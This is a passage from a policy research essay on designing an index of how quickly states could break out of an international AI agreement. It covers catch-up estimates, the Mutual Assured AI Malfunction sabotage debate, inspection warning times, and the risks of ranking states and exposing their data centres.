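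Estimates also go out of date even when nothing visible changes. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two countries pause AI development with one six months behind, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the capability gap has not changed. Each version of the index should therefore include a forecast for the next year or two.

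The definition of the forbidden event may also change. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the compute limits immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay posed a security risk. After any lasting change, researchers should publish estimates under both the old and new definitions for at least one version of the index. Otherwise readers could mistake a new rule for a change in a country's capacity, as they could when new indicators moved the United Kingdom down Stanford's ranking.

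### Testing the index

Some parts of the index are easy to test. Two researchers can check the coding's reliability by coding the same sites separately and comparing their entries. Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with other evidence of sites' capacity, and the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values. Where a developer has published the number of chips and the length of a training run, anyone can check the formula.

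The full estimate is harder to test because no state has broken out of an AI agreement. The closest substitute is the time that followers took to match earlier models. Researchers could use only the evidence available on the day a leading model was released to estimate when each competitor could match it. If the index gives 80 percent ranges, about 16 of every 20 actual dates should fall inside them. The ranges should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that every follower takes four months, the average Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026. Mark Bell's test of nuclear proliferation models shows that beating a simple rule can be surprisingly hard.

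Past lags are not the same as breakout times, though. Followers have usually begun work before the leader releases its model, so the gap between the two releases leaves out part of the effort. They may also have learned from the leader along the way. Gan separates the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need if the leader stopped. When the leader stops, the follower runs out of new ideas to copy as it closes the gap. With constant research speeds, and a follower that had been keeping pace until then, Gan derives:

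catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here *u* is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, so a follower with a six-month lag would need a year to catch up. That value of *u* comes from the AI Futures Project's assumptions about lags and catch-up times, and nobody has measured it directly. An index that treated a six-month lag as a six-month breakout time could be wrong by a factor of two.

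Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company trying to match a competitor has to make money and may have other priorities, while a government in a crisis could give all its chips to one project. Researchers should also include developers that have tried to match a model but not yet succeeded, and record how long they have been trying. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake in the historical averages for centrifuge programmes.

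The best-documented followers are mostly Chinese and American companies. Success in predicting how soon they match a model would be weak evidence about how quickly a country such as Malaysia could use the clusters on its territory.

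## What could such an index be used for, and how could it mislead?

The main uses of an AI breakout index would be to help researchers test whether AI capacity deters or provokes rivals, and to help negotiators estimate how much warning an agreement would give its members. Negotiators could use it sooner, because they mainly need the breakout times. Researchers also need a record of conflicts over AI, and that record is still short and mostly involves two states.

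### Predictions about sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. In its account, they would sabotage the rival's project, first covertly and then, if that failed, by openly attacking data centres. Fear of sabotage might then stop either side from seeking dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its main example of a trigger for sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

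The theory is hard to test because it is consistent with both many attacks and none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for both, since the threat of sabotage might be enough to make countries police themselves. To tell deterrence from indifference, researchers have to know whether a state held back from something it could have done, and breakout times would help them judge that. If a state stays two months away from a forbidden system for years while its rivals threaten it, deterrence is at least a plausible explanation. If the state is five years away, it may not have been able to build the system anyway.

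In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop an AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

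Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that states may not dare to attack. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also expect attacks to be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on tracing them, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the saboteur is. That may be true, but researchers still couldn't assign an anonymous attack to a directed dyad-year, which requires a known challenger.

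Other papers differ over which side would attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They think such a war is unlikely, but that a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI would be more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring more economic growth.

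With breakout times for both states, researchers could compare these predictions:

| Argument | Attacks by the state that is behind | Attacks by the state that is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | More likely as the leader nears dominance, unless the threat makes it stop | No clear prediction |
| Burdette and Demelash | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but less so |
| Root's one-round model | Expected | Expected |
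| Wildeford and Delaney | Doubtful, because of escalation and uncertain results | Doubtful, for the same reasons |

### Which outcomes could researchers study now?

Export controls are the easiest outcome to code, because governments publish and date them. But they also affect the index, since a state that can't import chips ends up with fewer. A study that compared chip counts and controls from the same year might conclude that having few chips attracts controls, when the controls had caused the shortage. Researchers should therefore use the chip count from before each control. Sanctions on AI companies raise the same problem.

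Cyber operations are harder because their motives are often unclear. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (David Jones, 2026) reports a campaign lasting several years against targets that included power companies and the Department of Energy. AI could be a motive for such attacks, since data centres need electricity and the department's laboratories run some of the largest government supercomputers. But hackers could have many other reasons to break into a power company, such as preparing for a war over Taiwan. Researchers could record the probability that AI was the motive and check whether their results hold when they exclude the doubtful cases.

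Influence campaigns can have a clearer link to AI. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm that tried to turn Americans against AI. Polls showed that opposition to data centres was already widespread, so the campaign may have changed little. It would still belong in the data as a very mild hostile act.

Researchers could also repeat Fuhrmann's comparison of United Nations votes to see whether states vote more alike after one of them gains AI capacity. This would cover more countries. But as with enrichment technology, suppliers may favour friendly customers, so closer relations might lead to more AI capacity rather than result from it.

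Whichever of these outcomes is studied, there are too few cases. Five years of data on 195 countries would produce 189,150 directed dyad-years, but only ten would pair the United States with China. If chip numbers and tension over Taiwan both rose during those years, a regression could not reliably separate their effects. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI facilities, whatever the two sides thought about the AI race.

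For now, researchers would learn more from studying single events closely, for example by examining what China did in the months before and after an American company opened a record-sized cluster. They could also publish their predictions in advance, so nobody can adjust the theory after seeing the outcome.

### Coding a state's aims

A study that recorded only states' AI capacity could average together the opposite effects of states that race and states that hold back, as some nuclear studies may have done. The index would therefore need to record each state's aims separately from its capacity.

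Fuhrmann's test for a racing programme depends on a decision by the country's leadership, which makes it hard to apply to the United States, where companies lead AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that several of these companies explicitly aim for AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The government has awarded four of them military contracts, but that does not amount to a decision to seek dominance. People coding the index from company statements would therefore classify the United States as a racing state, while those looking for a government decision might not.

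Foreign governments may not draw this distinction. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI built by a private company. The two beliefs could lead to quite different decisions about sabotage.

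Official promises are weak evidence too. A government that wanted dominance could promise restraint until it was strong enough to break its word. Even a sincere promise may not last, because new officials take over and existing ones may change their minds once dominance seems possible. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that a government would lose a lot by breaking, but they warn that the gains from dominance could outweigh almost any loss.

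Coders also shouldn't infer a country's aims from its capacity. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A large Chinese computing cluster may have a purely commercial purpose.

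A workable code would have four dated entries for each state: the government's stated aims, the leading companies' stated aims, any steps towards restraint that involve sacrifice (such as accepting inspections), and what rival governments appear to believe. Coders would probably disagree often, particularly about rivals' beliefs, so the index should publish each coder's judgements and the documents they used.

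### How much warning would an agreement give?

Suppose two parties, K and L, sign an agreement. K would need 150 days to break out and L would need 600. Inspectors visit both every 90 days and need another 30 days to confirm a violation. A party that starts cheating just after a visit can therefore work for about 120 days before the other party knows.

| | If K cheats | If L cheats |
|---|---|---|
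| Breakout time | 150 days | 600 days |
| Longest time until confirmation | 120 days | 120 days |
| Warning for the other party | 30 days | 480 days |

K can break out four times as fast as L, but K gets sixteen times as much warning as L does. To give both parties 90 days of warning, inspectors would have to visit K every 30 days but could visit L every 480 days. K might resent the unequal treatment, but a shared index would at least give the negotiators a common reason for it.

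Imperfect inspections widen the gap. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation, K has an even chance of finishing undetected, because only one visit comes early enough. L would get six such visits, so its chance of escaping all of them would be 1 in 64. That assumes the visits are independent, which is optimistic, since a hiding place that works once may well work again.

The estimate of K's breakout time could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because the required compute is so uncertain. If K needed only 50 days, it could finish before the next visit. Even visits every 20 days would leave no warning. Negotiators should therefore plan around the low end of the range, which in this case would require continuous monitoring or a limit on K's chips.

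The same calculation applies to the dispute over MAIM. Abecassis fears that a state could turn permitted AI into a decisive advantage too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years. With these inspections, four months would leave no warning and two years would leave about 20 months, so "months to years" includes both cases where the inspections would fail and cases where they would leave ample time to respond. Abecassis would prefer an agreement that draws the line earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. If a violator had to spend another 120 days on a forbidden step that inspectors could see, the other party would gain 120 days of warning.

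### Pressure to change the scores

Governments may try to influence a published index once others act on it. Political scientists call rankings and ratings of states *global performance indicators*. Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *Introduction* that these indicators gain influence mainly through repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputations.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there, shows how an index can influence investors and governments. An experiment in *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the ranking affected how professional investors saw a country's opportunities. India responded to the ranking by organising an effort across several government agencies.

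The ranking also created pressure inside the bank. In June 2020 the bank received internal reports of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to LatestLY's *World Bank to Discontinue Doing Business Report*, an investigation found that top bank officials had applied pressure in 2017 to raise China's ranking. Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* quotes another finding that Simeon Djankov overruled the report's team and demanded that it leave out three reforms in Azerbaijan. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report in September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital.

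A state under an AI agreement would usually want to look slow to break out. It could report working chips as broken or move some to a friendly country. It could also divide a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents into eleven clusters of about 909, each just below the proposed cut-off for a facility row. Without an agreement, the same government might want to look strong and announce data centres it had no money to build.

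The proposed rules for broken chips and small clusters would make some of these tricks less useful, but preventing pressure on staff requires other safeguards. The index should be run by an organisation that does not answer to any of the governments it covers, and that organisation should keep a public log of who changed each entry and why.

### Could a ranking encourage a race?

A ranking would put the state with the shortest breakout time first, though an AI agreement should not reward that. Kelley and Simmons's *Governance by Other Means* describes how rankings can provoke competition between states without any law requiring it. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) accuses the *Doing Business* ranking of driving a "race to the bottom" in labour rights and environmental protection. The institute campaigned against the ranking, so its account is partisan. Still, a breakout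 ranking could plausibly encourage governments to buy chips for prestige.

The index could also frighten rivals. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military, because stability depends on what other leaders believe. A headline that a rival was "two months from breakout" might push a nervous government to act, even if the published range ran from three weeks to seven months. Researchers could list countries alphabetically and put the range before the central estimate, though journalists could still rank the countries themselves.

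### Exposing data centres

A detailed index could help someone choose targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that states might target clusters of data centres, much as Cold War target lists included airfields, nuclear silos and the facilities that served them. Major powers can already find large sites by satellite, so the index would probably be more useful to small states and armed groups, especially if it identified the one site or power connection that a whole project depended on.

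In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that intrusive monitoring could reveal algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Governments might therefore refuse to admit inspectors if their findings went straight into a public file.

Whether exposure is harmful overall depends partly on which theory of deterrence one accepts. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making AI facilities more resilient, so that attacking them is less worthwhile. A government that followed their advice would have good reason to keep its weak points out of the index.

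### The case for publishing

Secrecy is also dangerous. In the same volume as Mueller's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which states are unsure of one another's AI capabilities and intentions. A government that overestimates a rival may needlessly attack or speed up its own programme. A public estimate could correct that mistake if the government trusted it.

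Publication would matter most to countries without large intelligence services. The United States and China will estimate each other's capacity whether or not anyone publishes an index. Without one, a smaller member of an agreement would have to rely on the estimates of an ally, which may have reasons to exaggerate. Publication would also let outside researchers correct errors that an official agency had missed or chosen not to fix. But the irregularities in *Doing Business* came to light through internal reports, so staff who report interference would also need protection.

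The best compromise is probably to publish the method, the national ranges and the records of large sites that are already public. Inspectors could keep details of power connections, security and small government clusters confidential. An independent panel with access to the full file could check the national figures and publish any disagreements.
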